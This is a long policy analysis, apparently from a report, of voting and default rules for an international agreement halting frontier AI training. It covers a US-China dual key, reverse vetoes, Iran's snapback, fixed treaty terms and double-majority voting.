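Taiwan would cause a problem under any wording. Its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, and China would object to its joining. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan for decades with Beijing's tacit assent, although Taiwan has no seat at the agency. A halt agreement could copy this arrangement for inspections, but Taiwan would then have no vote.

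### Frontier status after years without training

When a halt begins, the leading states are fairly easy to identify, because their companies have recently released the most capable models. Five years later, those models would still be the most capable ones anyone could legally have trained, so a ranking of states by their models would still reflect the year before the halt.

The basis for calling a state advanced would have changed during the halt. Engineers who had trained large models would have retired, taken other work or moved abroad. If the agreement also restricted research into better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, published papers would no longer show who was ahead. A country that had secretly continued such research might be the most advanced, but it could not claim the seat without admitting the violation.

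Nuclear programmes are easier to compare over time, because the IAEA's members kept building and running reactors while they renounced weapons. Even so, the Board came to follow custom when designating states. An AI council would have less evidence, so it would probably also designate the same states every year.

The halt would still let developers train small models, so the Council could compare the best model from each country at the same amount of compute. This would test current skill, but it would reward governments for better algorithms, which make more capable models possible under a fixed compute limit.

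The Council could instead base the seats on data centres, chip factories and inspection services, which would remain visible. These indicate which governments can enforce or break the halt, but not who best understands the dangers of the next model, and that understanding is the main reason to give advanced states a special place in the decision. If the negotiators want that knowledge on the Council, they could give the original frontier states seats for a fixed number of years, while their experience is recent, and let them expire unless the full membership votes to renew them.

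## Requiring both the United States and China to consent

A rule can also give the two leading AI powers a dual key, meaning that a decision takes effect only if both consent. The term comes from nuclear weapons under joint control. From 1959 to 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles at bases in England. A British officer held the key that launched the missile and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so neither country could use a Thor without the other.

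Under a dual key, forbidden training could resume only if Washington and Beijing both agreed. The arrangement would bind rivals instead of allies, and nothing physical would enforce it. A Thor crew could not arm the warhead without the American key, but a government could break a halt by switching on its own chips. Scher and colleagues describe hardware that would change this. Manufacturers could build locks into new AI chips so that the chips stop working unless several states keep approving their use, or the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. Scher and colleagues left both out of their draft agreement to keep its deterrents to a minimum.

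### The decision rules in the 2025 draft

That draft, from November 2025, is the fullest version of a dual key for AI. It has unlimited duration and no clause on ending the halt, so members would have to lift it by raising the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP or amending the agreement. Amendments and all other "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council, including adding a member, need the consensus of its American and Chinese members. Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council can invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote.

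A technical body under a Director-General does the daily work, and each Council member can veto its decisions. If China does not respond to a decision, the decision stands, whereas under a consensus requirement China's silence would block it. The Council may delegate powers to the technical body on these terms. The technical body can also authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The halt could therefore loosen through exceptions that neither the United States nor China vetoed.

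The two governments also control individual training runs. A run above 10²² FLOP in any member country can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. A French hospital that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both, unless the technical body had exempted its field. French inspectors would have no such power over a run in the United States or China.

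In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If researchers discovered a method that made a run of 10²³ FLOP as dangerous as one of 10²⁴ used to be, the Director-General could cut the limit tenfold that day, but the old limit would return within a month if either government objected. The dual key therefore lets either government block tightening as well as loosening. Because better algorithms weaken a fixed limit over time, a government that wanted to relax the halt might only have to keep refusing to tighten it.

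The draft also extends the veto to enforcement. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs Council consensus, and apparently so does a finding that a country has broken the agreement. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of their own sites. Bernard Baruch wanted to deny the great powers this kind of protection in 1946. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for the veto by leaving some enforcement outside the Council. The United States and China each run their own verification, and any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project may act against it, by sabotage or even military force as a last resort. No Council member can veto such an attack in advance, but an attack on a great power's data centres could start a war.

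A government whose proposals the other keeps vetoing can withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time it must give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. Neither great power seems likely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

### An earlier draft with fifteen votes

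*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of much of the same text, has a very different council. The draft, from the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book by two leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives one seat and one vote each to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. None has a veto. The Director-General's emergency changes also expire after 30 days without approval, but here the Council first seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of those voting.

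With all fifteen members voting, eight could raise the compute limit, so the ten elected members could do it even if all five permanent members objected. An exception for medical technology would need two-thirds of the Council, or ten votes. Oddly, it would take fewer votes to relax the halt for everyone than to exempt one safe use. The earlier draft is also more lenient towards permitted runs, since a run below 10²⁴ FLOP counts as approved if officials do not respond within 30 days.

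Scher and colleagues write that their two-member Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", meaning the Board of the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison suits the earlier draft much better, because the IAEA's Board usually decides by majority and can outvote the United States and China together. A council of two that needs consensus more closely resembles the Cold War arms control treaties that Scher and colleagues also cite, under which Washington and Moscow checked each other's compliance. But those treaties limited only the weapons of the countries that negotiated them, whereas this Council would decide what AI every country in the agreement may train.

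### Does the argument for two keys hold?

The case for a dual key has three steps:

1. Only the United States and China could each wreck the halt alone.
2. Neither will join if other countries can outvote it.
3. Therefore both must hold a key.

The first step is false if taken literally. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents running at full capacity would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, and 1,000 would reach it in about 12 days. Many governments have that much hardware on their territory. A better version is that the other members could probably force any of these governments to stop, but could not force the United States or China. Even this version may justify requiring consent from more than two countries, because Russia, France and Britain have nuclear weapons and would also be hard to coerce. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent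 members of the Security Council will join only if the agreement serves their interests, and they leave the Council's membership open to negotiation.

It is less clear how to treat countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary of another proposal for joint American and Chinese control, locates the companies that design and make AI chips in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". This underrates the influence that Taiwan has through its chip factories and the Netherlands through its monopoly on lithography machines. Neither government can switch off chips already in American data centres, but a halt might last for decades, long enough for slower forms of influence to matter. A supplier that sold outside the agreement could equip a new developer within a few years, and one that opposed resumption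 could refuse to make chips for resumed development.

The technical lead could change over time, but the draft gives vetoes only to the United States and China, and either would keep its veto even if it fell far behind. If India became able to train frontier models, it would need both countries' consent to get a veto. Both would have a reason to refuse, because India could then block decisions they wanted.

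The second step is more plausible. Both governments accept that they can lose votes at the IAEA, but its Board cannot tell them whether they may build weapons. A vote on resuming training would matter far more to them. However, a key only lets a government block a change it opposes, not obtain one it wants. An American president who refused to let thirteen other countries keep American data centres under the limit might be even less willing to give China that power alone. The dual key therefore suits governments that fear early resumption more than an endless halt, which may not include a government confident of its lead.

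Even if the first two steps are right, they show only that the United States and China must each be able to block a decision. The agreement could still require other countries' support.

### Four ways the votes could fall

Suppose the United States leads in AI and China trails. The table compares the dual key with the earlier draft's fifteen-member council, where eight votes would end the halt. It assumes the other thirteen members all agree with each other.

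| Who wants to resume training | Dual key | Council of 15, others want to keep the halt | Council of 15, others want to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Halt ends | Halt continues | Halt ends |
| United States only | Halt continues | Halt continues | Halt ends |
| China only | Halt continues | Halt continues | Halt ends |

Under the dual key, the other countries cannot affect the outcome. On the larger council, they can decide it by voting together, whatever the great powers want, so those powers would probably reject such a council.

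If both governments want to resume training, the halt ends, but their agreement does not show that training has become safe. They might agree because alignment research has succeeded, or because each suspects the other of running a secret project and prefers an open race. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's forecasters estimate that a government could hide about 1.5% of its chips and would need more than a decade to develop a dangerous lead with them. If they are right, suspicion would become more reasonable the longer the halt lasted.

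**Only the United States wants to resume.** China blocks the decision, perhaps because it finds the evidence of safety weak, or perhaps because the United States, with far more compute, would win a restarted race. Other governments could not easily tell which reason decided China's vote. The United States could wait, offer China something in return for its consent, or leave the agreement.

**Only the follower wants to resume.** China could be in this position if it built up its chip industry during the halt and expected to overtake the United States. The United States could refuse to resume and keep the lead it had when the halt began. China would then see the halt as a way to keep it in second place. One of Plan A's authors remarked that the party falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal than the party in front. By the same reasoning, a follower has less reason to stay in a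 deal as it catches up.

**If the United States and China both want to resume and most other countries object,** the halt still ends. The objectors' cooperation mattered during the halt because they helped stop developers from moving abroad and smugglers from moving chips. Once the two largest powers are training AI again, a small country that turns away inspectors hardly hurts them. Most countries excluded from the decision would lose their influence just when they needed it, though chip suppliers would keep some.

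### Selling consent

A government that needs one rival's consent can offer it something unrelated to AI in return. Suppose the American government values resumption at 100, the Chinese government thinks it would leave China 60 worse off, and the rest of the world would lose 200. If the United States gave China tariff cuts that were an 80 loss to itself and an 80 gain to China, each government would come out 20 ahead. The world as a whole would lose 160, and the countries that bore the loss would have no part in the bargain.

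Governments can also buy votes on a larger council, where the buyer needs more votes but can choose the cheapest sellers. Under a dual key, China would be the only seller and could charge almost the full 100. The United States could likewise charge for its consent if China wanted to resume. A government could also sell its approval of an emergency tightening, which would lapse after 30 days without that approval.

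No government yet has a vote on ending an AI halt that it could trade for concessions, but American and Chinese officials already discuss AI alongside trade. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* before the September talks in New York that the two sides would discuss AI, trade and rare earths, the metals whose supply China dominates. The November summit in Shenzhen covered AI guardrails, about $60 billion in tariff reductions, Chinese purchases of American farm products and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Discussing these subjects together does not prove that anyone traded one for another. Negotiators can also exclude a subject, as they did with chip export controls when Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents in September.

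Such bargains can be useful, as when a trade concession persuades a reluctant government to join the halt. But a government paid to lift the halt would be deciding on price rather than danger. Members could limit this by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify resumption. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a similar agreement for slowing down, in which the two governments would settle on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on the steps that must follow. For resumption, they could require a published technical finding before either government votes. A government could then sell its vote only after a favourable finding.

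### Plan A and "bargaining clout"

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) leaves more to negotiation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends this scenario rather than predicting it. In it, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Each country can destroy the other's compute if it accepts the loss of its own. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

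One episode in the scenario shows how the parties decide what to forbid. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI system learn new skills while in use. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban because a safety test before release would no longer show what the system could do later. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that covers both countries. The scenario generalises from this that countries ban whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe.

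A critic on the forum LessWrong objected, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, that this is not a decision procedure, because nobody assigns the clout or counts the votes. The phrase only describes who wins an argument. International agreements normally narrow such arguments, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is meant to do. Without a procedure, the two governments would have no option between shouting and destroying each other's compute. The threat of destruction would also be less stable than nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect a missile launch, while experts may disagree for months about whether an AI project is dangerous. The critic suspected that the omission was deliberate, since a procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

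One author replied that they had debated how much structure to include and still thought their choice the best one, but would gladly adopt a better governance structure if somebody proposed one that worked. Even without it, he argued, open research and the mutual threat would be a significant improvement on the present race. The critic answered that the missing structure could prevent the deal, because to avoid an uncertain risk from AI, leaders would have to accept the definite risk that a rival could cripple their economy.

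The critic is right that the clout formula cannot settle a dispute, because it doesn't specify what happens if Xi refuses. The draft by Scher and colleagues does specify this. A training run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so the Chinese company's method would stay forbidden until the technical body added it, and the United States could veto the addition. If the method were already on the list, China could veto its removal. This rule is clear, but it makes the outcome depend on which government wants the change rather than on who is right about the danger. The author's reply is still reasonable as a comparison with having no agreement, and the two leaders could still threaten each other before a formal vote.

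### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government currently wants a halt. Bessent dismissed a pause on 8 September, arguing that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). A week later, Curi and Caputo wrote that the administration had "flatly rejected" the industry's calls to slow down, though Bessent was willing to discuss shared risks with China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also rejected those calls and warned against "fear-mongering". Chinese experts interviewed in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), published by the state-run *Global Times*, saw both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China.

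The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. Bessent proposed the incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

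In a November speech, Bessent said the dialogue would let the governments exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails". They discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The next day, Bessent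 said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

China has not offered to stop training if the United States does, so Xi's requests for coordination do not amount to support for a halt. Neither government has agreed to limit the size of training runs, admit the other's inspectors to its data centres, share control of chip production, or give the other a veto over what its companies may train.

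## What happens when the vote fails: reverse vetoes and snapback

Under a dual key, the United States and China can each refuse a proposal, but the effect of a refusal depends on what happens to the halt if they don't agree. Suppose the United States wants to resume training and China does not. If the halt lasts until both agree to end it, China can keep it in force by refusing to end it. If the halt expires unless both agree to renew it, the United States can end it by refusing to renew it.

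The UN Security Council has tried both defaults, and a third designed specially for Iran.

### Iraq and the reverse veto

A veto usually stops the Security Council from acting, but it can also stop the Council from ending sanctions it has already imposed. The American legal scholar David Caron called this the reverse veto in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). Imposing sanctions takes the votes of at least nine of the 15 members. If the sanctions have no end date, they continue until a new resolution lifts them, and any permanent member can veto that resolution.

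The main case was Iraq, on which the Council imposed a near-total trade embargo in August 1990, days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait. A war drove the troops out early the next year, but the embargo stayed, now to press Iraq to disarm. Under Resolution 687 of April 1991, the ban on buying Iraqi goods would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. The Council reviewed the sanctions regularly, but they stayed unchanged if its members disagreed.

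During the 1990s, France and Russia came to favour easing the embargo. American leaders indicated that the embargo should stay as long as Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq, a condition that was not in the resolution. The reverse veto let the United States apply a stricter test than the Council's without persuading any other member. The Council lifted the trade embargo only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Hussein. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, so the doubts were reasonable, but a central condition for ending the embargo may have been largely met for more than a decade without the members agreeing that it was.

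The embargo also weakened while it lasted. As Iraqi civilians suffered, the Council let the government sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and smugglers sold more outside the scheme. A halt that members could not end would probably weaken through exemptions and evasion too.

### Sanctions with an end date

From 2000 the UN Security Council increasingly put time limits on new sanctions. Security Council Report's *S/RES/2219* summarises a typical example, a resolution that renewed an arms embargo, travel ban and asset freeze on Ivory Coast only until 30 April 2016. Anyone who wanted to keep such measures in place after that had to win another vote.

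If sanctions have a time limit, a permanent member can't use a reverse veto to keep them in place past that date, but it can end them by vetoing their renewal. In August 2023, 13 of the 15 members voted to renew sanctions on Mali, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions ended.

As another remedy, Caron suggested that the resolution creating a measure set a different voting rule for ending it. A halt agreement could likewise require American and Chinese consent to begin the halt, but let two-thirds of the members end it without a veto. The halt would still continue by default, but no single government could prolong it forever. However, both countries would have to agree in advance to give up their vetoes over resumption, and a government that feared early resumption would be the least willing to do so.

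### How the Iran snapback worked

In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme and accept inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Council would vote on continuing the relief instead of on restoring the sanctions, so a veto would bring the sanctions back.

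The procedure, called snapback, is in Resolution 2231, which the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) prints in full:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. It does not have to prove the charge first.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
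3. If the complaining state announces within the 30 days that the problem is solved, the relief continues.
4. If not, and the Council has not adopted the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A veto at the second step therefore brings the sanctions back. Any participating state could start the process, but only a permanent member could be sure of the result. Germany, for example, had no veto, so the Council could vote to continue the relief despite a German complaint.

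Other parts of the resolution also set outcomes that needed no further Council vote. The original sanctions ended when the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed steps. A commission set up under the deal reviewed proposed nuclear sales to Iran, and its recommendations took effect unless the Council rejected them within five working days, so a permanent member could protect a recommended sale by vetoing the rejection. The resolution would expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day, unless the sanctions had returned by then.

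### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Council of Iranian violations and claimed the right to restore the sanctions. American lawyers pointed out that Resolution 2231 names the United States as a participant and contains no procedure for removing it. Most other members of the Council, including Britain and France, answered that the United States had stopped being a participant when it left the deal.

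The Council's president declined to put a resolution to a vote. After the 30 days had passed, the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but the UN and most other governments ignored the declaration. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The other governments blocked the United States without a veto, by refusing to accept that the countdown to renewed sanctions had started. The drafters had made the return of sanctions automatic, but it still depended on someone recognising the complaint as valid, and the resolution named no judge to settle a dispute over that.

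### The European attempt of 2025

Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they complained on 28 August 2025, the date recorded in the draft resolution that the UN Security Council (2025) then voted on. They had to act before the whole arrangement expired that October.

The Security Council voted on continuing relief on 19 September. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Russia argued before the vote that there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for snapback and called the three European countries "chronic violators". Four members voted for the resolution, nine against, and two abstained.

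China and Russia tried again on 26 September with a proposal to extend the sanctions relief for six months, but it failed by the same count. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia in favour, with Guyana and South Korea abstaining. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, when it was already 28 September in London.

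The effect of the reversed question is easy to see if the same 15 governments vote on an ordinary resolution to reimpose sanctions:

| Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the relief? (actual vote) | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions return |
| Reimpose the sanctions? (hypothetical vote) | 9 | 4 | 2 | Russia and China veto, so relief continues |

The design worked as intended. Russia and China opposed the sanctions but could not stop them, because they had no resolution to veto.

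This was an easy test of snapback, though. A resolution needs nine votes, and the one to continue sanctions relief won only four, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. The hardest test would be a single permanent member trying to restore sanctions against the wishes of nearly everyone else. The American attempt in 2020 came close to that and failed.

### Sanctions without monitors

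Iran's president called the decision unfair, unjust and illegal, as Stimson (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects China-Russia resolution extending Iran nuclear sanctions relief*. Russia and China refuse to recognise it. In their view the snapback never took place, so Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and the Council has finished with the matter. Each side's reading of the text is consistent if one accepts its view of whether the European complaint was valid.

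UN officials sided with the Europeans. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, they count the sanctions as in force from 27 September 2025 and have put the official sanctions list back online. When the Council met on the subject in June 2026, Russia called the officials' position unlawful and demanded a vote on whether to hold the meeting. Russia lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and could not block the meeting because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

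Russia and China have had more success against the monitoring of the sanctions. At the June meeting, the American delegate complained that two members were blocking the sanctions committee's regular report. Liberia proposed that UN officials produce interim reports instead. On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, and the next day Russia and China opposed a push to revive the committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

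A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to renew the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions. Eleven members had voted for the resolution. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) notes that the panel existed only on paper, because the Council had never approved its proposed members. A Russian veto likewise ended expert monitoring of the North Korea sanctions in 2024, although those sanctions also remain in force.

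The sanctions on Iran now last until the Council lifts them, so the United States, Britain and France each have a reverse veto: any of them can keep the sanctions in place by vetoing their removal. The panel's mandate expired after a year, so Russia and China could end it by vetoing its renewal. The United States began pushing for a new multilateral monitoring body on 1 October (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). In September, France had said only that it would study how to enforce the sanctions. Associated Press mentioned a monitoring team that includes France, Germany, Britain and the United States as one possibility, following the example set after the North Korea panel ended.

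A halt could be split in the same way. If the compute limit lasted indefinitely but the inspectors needed a new mandate every year, a government that wanted to train above the limit could veto the inspectors' renewal without touching the limit itself. The inspectors' mandate should therefore last as long as the limit.

### Four defaults for a halt

The table applies four designs to an agreement in which the United States and China both hold keys. "Deadlock" means that one of them refuses to agree.

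| Design | Result of deadlock | Who gains from it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halt lasts until both lift it | Halt continues | The government that fears resumption, or expects to lose a restarted race | Sanctions on Iraq |
| The halt expires unless both renew it | Training may resume | The government readiest to train | Sanctions on Mali |
| Both lift the halt, but either can restore it by complaining | After a complaint, the halt returns | The government that complains | Snapback on Iran |
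| Both lift the halt in steps, and each step lapses unless both reconfirm it | The compute limit falls back to its earlier level | The government that prefers the lower limit | An offer to Iraq in 1999 |

In the last precedent, the Council offered in December 1999 to suspend the civilian embargo on Iraq for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors. Each suspension would have required a new decision, so a permanent member could have ended the relief by vetoing its renewal. Iraq rejected the terms, so the arrangement was never used.

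Countries without a key have no say in any of the four designs, but a deadlock can still help them. Under the first design, it helps those that fear a dangerous model, and under the second, it helps those waiting for the treatments or economic growth that new AI might bring.

The third and fourth designs both favour caution after a halt has ended. Under snapback, a worried government must publicly accuse its rival, perhaps by revealing intelligence, and start a dispute over whether the accusation is true. It only has to withhold its signature under lapsing steps, which makes both caution and abuse easier. For example, China could let a step lapse because an American company had pulled ahead, without having to claim that anything was unsafe.

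Lapsing steps would also make large investments risky. A company might hesitate to build a data centre for training if its permission could expire after six months. Steps lasting several years would give investors more certainty, but the limit would take longer to fall back after a mistake. As a compromise, negotiators could make each step last one generation of models, including a period of testing before the next decision.

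The emergency limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues have the least cautious default, because a tighter limit lapses after 30 days unless approved. Under the opposite default, the tighter limit would stay in force until both governments agreed to relax it.

### Restoring a halt after someone has trained a model

Snapback suits measures that restrict ongoing activity. When the sanctions on Iran returned, banks could freeze its assets and ports could refuse its weapons from then on. A restored halt could likewise stop the next training run, but it would not remove a model that a developer had finished the week before.

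Even for Iran, snapback restored the sanctions more fully than the conditions they were meant to bring back. It reimposed the penalties for enriching uranium but did not remove the uranium Iran had already enriched, whose location is uncertain. The IAEA has put that stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Inspectors have been unable to verify it since Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, according to the Associated Press.

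A trained model would be harder still to recover. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could delete its copies in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could not be sure it had deleted them all. If the developer had published the model, other people could still have copies. Its engineers would also remember what they had learned about training it.

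The 30-day clock is another problem, because Iran kept its sanctions relief while the clock ran. Under the same rule in an AI halt, a developer that expected to lose the vote would have a month to finish its model. In 30 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at full capacity would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, some 260 times the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At a more realistic 40% of capacity, it would still exceed the limit about a hundredfold. To prevent this, the complaint would have to stop all runs above the old limit, and the vote would then decide whether they could continue.

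Resolution 2231 also protected companies that had relied on the sanctions relief, by not applying returning sanctions retroactively to contracts signed before the sanctions returned, if the business was consistent with the deal and the old resolutions. An equivalent rule for AI would let developers keep using any model they had trained while training was legal. That would be fair to them, but it would reward whoever trained the most before a complaint arrived. If developers knew they might have to surrender these models, they would have less reason to rush their training but more reason to hide copies.

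The more fundamental difference is that sanctions work through other countries, which stop trading with the offender, while a halt works only if the state that wants to train stops training. If Russia and China ignore the sanctions on Iran, American and European sanctions still hurt it. But if China restored a halt and the United States called the complaint invalid, as Russia did with the European complaint against Iran, American developers could keep training and the snapback would have failed completely.

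Snapback could still work for a small first step. Suppose the members raised the limit tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, on the condition that new models stayed in inspected data centres until both key holders confirmed the step. Developers could not publish the models or copy them elsewhere. If tests went badly, inspectors would know where the models were, and a restored halt could require their deletion with some chance of success. This depends on the data centres being secure and on the first warning sign being less serious than a model escaping its makers' control. Snapback can limit how far a mistake spreads, but members must still judge the next model correctly before they vote to lift the halt.

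### Finke's fixed term

Treaty drafters have mostly avoided defining when a danger is over. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear arms, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Some had fixed terms, such as 15 years for the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms and an initial 25 years for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of the treaties focus instead on how a dissatisfied state can leave. Even a withdrawal can lead to a dispute like the one over Iran, since many parties still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

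If a halt agreement had no rule for ending it, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, would let the members end it if all of them consented. Every member, from Tuvalu to the United States, would then have a reverse veto. A state could still argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed, for example because an outsider was about to overtake the members, but the Convention allows this only in narrow cases.

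Finke recommends that a halt agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the compute limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would have to accept these conditions, because otherwise some would find the organisation too strict and others too lax. If they still disagreed after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or terminate it. A member threatened by extraordinary events could also leave on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre.

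The plan borrows from the ozone treaties. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised mainly to do research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. This makes sense because by year four researchers may understand things that nobody could have written into the treaty at the start.

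Some candidate conditions for ending a halt rest on evidence that can change quickly. Finke describes a trial in which hired testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that had voted to end the halt after the first trial would have had reason to reverse its decision once the public results came in.

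The plan's weakness is that an extension apparently needs the members' agreement. If they agree on nothing, the halt ends after five years, whether or not anyone has solved the safety problem. A government that wanted to train could reject every proposed condition and wait. Finke rates a fixed time limit low on accuracy, meaning how well it tracks the real danger, but high on ease of verification, because anyone can check the date. Finke also warns that developers who expect the limit to expire could spend the last months preparing to train.

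A small change would keep most of the plan's advantages. Members would still have to vote on conditions by the fifth year, but the existing limit would stay in force if they failed to agree. The deadline would still press them to decide, but governments could no longer get training resumed by blocking a decision. Those that want to train would reasonably object that the halt could last as long as the embargo on Iraq. Finke mentions a variation that could answer this objection, in which a chosen group of members can approve the move to the next phase. The group's membership and voting rule would then determine how much disagreement the agreement could withstand.

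## Requiring two majorities at once

Under a double majority rule, a proposal passes only if it wins two separate counts, such as the number of states and their share of contributions. Unlike in a single weighted vote, strength in one count cannot make up for weakness in the other. Suppose the governments that want to end a halt hold 85% of the compute but govern only 35% of the people. They would win a simple majority, with 60%, if the treaty averaged the two figures into one vote, but would lose if it required more than half of each.

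Parity voting gives two groups of states equal vote totals, whatever their size. According to Forethought, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, a part of the World Bank Group that insures foreign investors against political risks, does this for developed and developing countries. Even with parity, a group whose members disagree can be outvoted. If each group has 50% of the votes, either can win a simple majority by voting together and attracting one member of the other. Some treaties therefore also require a majority within each group.

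### States and money at the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries and helps finance treaties on subjects such as climate change, biodiversity and mercury. It began as a pilot programme at the World Bank, where countries that contribute more money get more votes. Governments agreed on a new structure for the GEF in March 1994.

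The current rules are in the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023). The Council has 32 members, each representing a constituency of one or more countries. Sixteen come from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

The Council must first seek consensus. If "all practicable efforts" fail, any member can demand a formal vote. The proposal then needs the support of 60% of all participating countries, and those countries must account for 60% of all contributions. A Council member who represents several countries can cast each country's vote separately, so the 32 seats determine who negotiates but not how votes are counted.

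Countries with just over 40% by either count can block a proposal. This lets the main donors stop recipients from directing the donors' money, and lets the far more numerous recipients stop the donors from deciding alone. Contributions count cumulatively, so a donor that stops paying keeps its weight until other countries' payments dilute it. The Council has apparently held very few formal votes, if any.

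### How the ozone treaty stopped weighting votes by use

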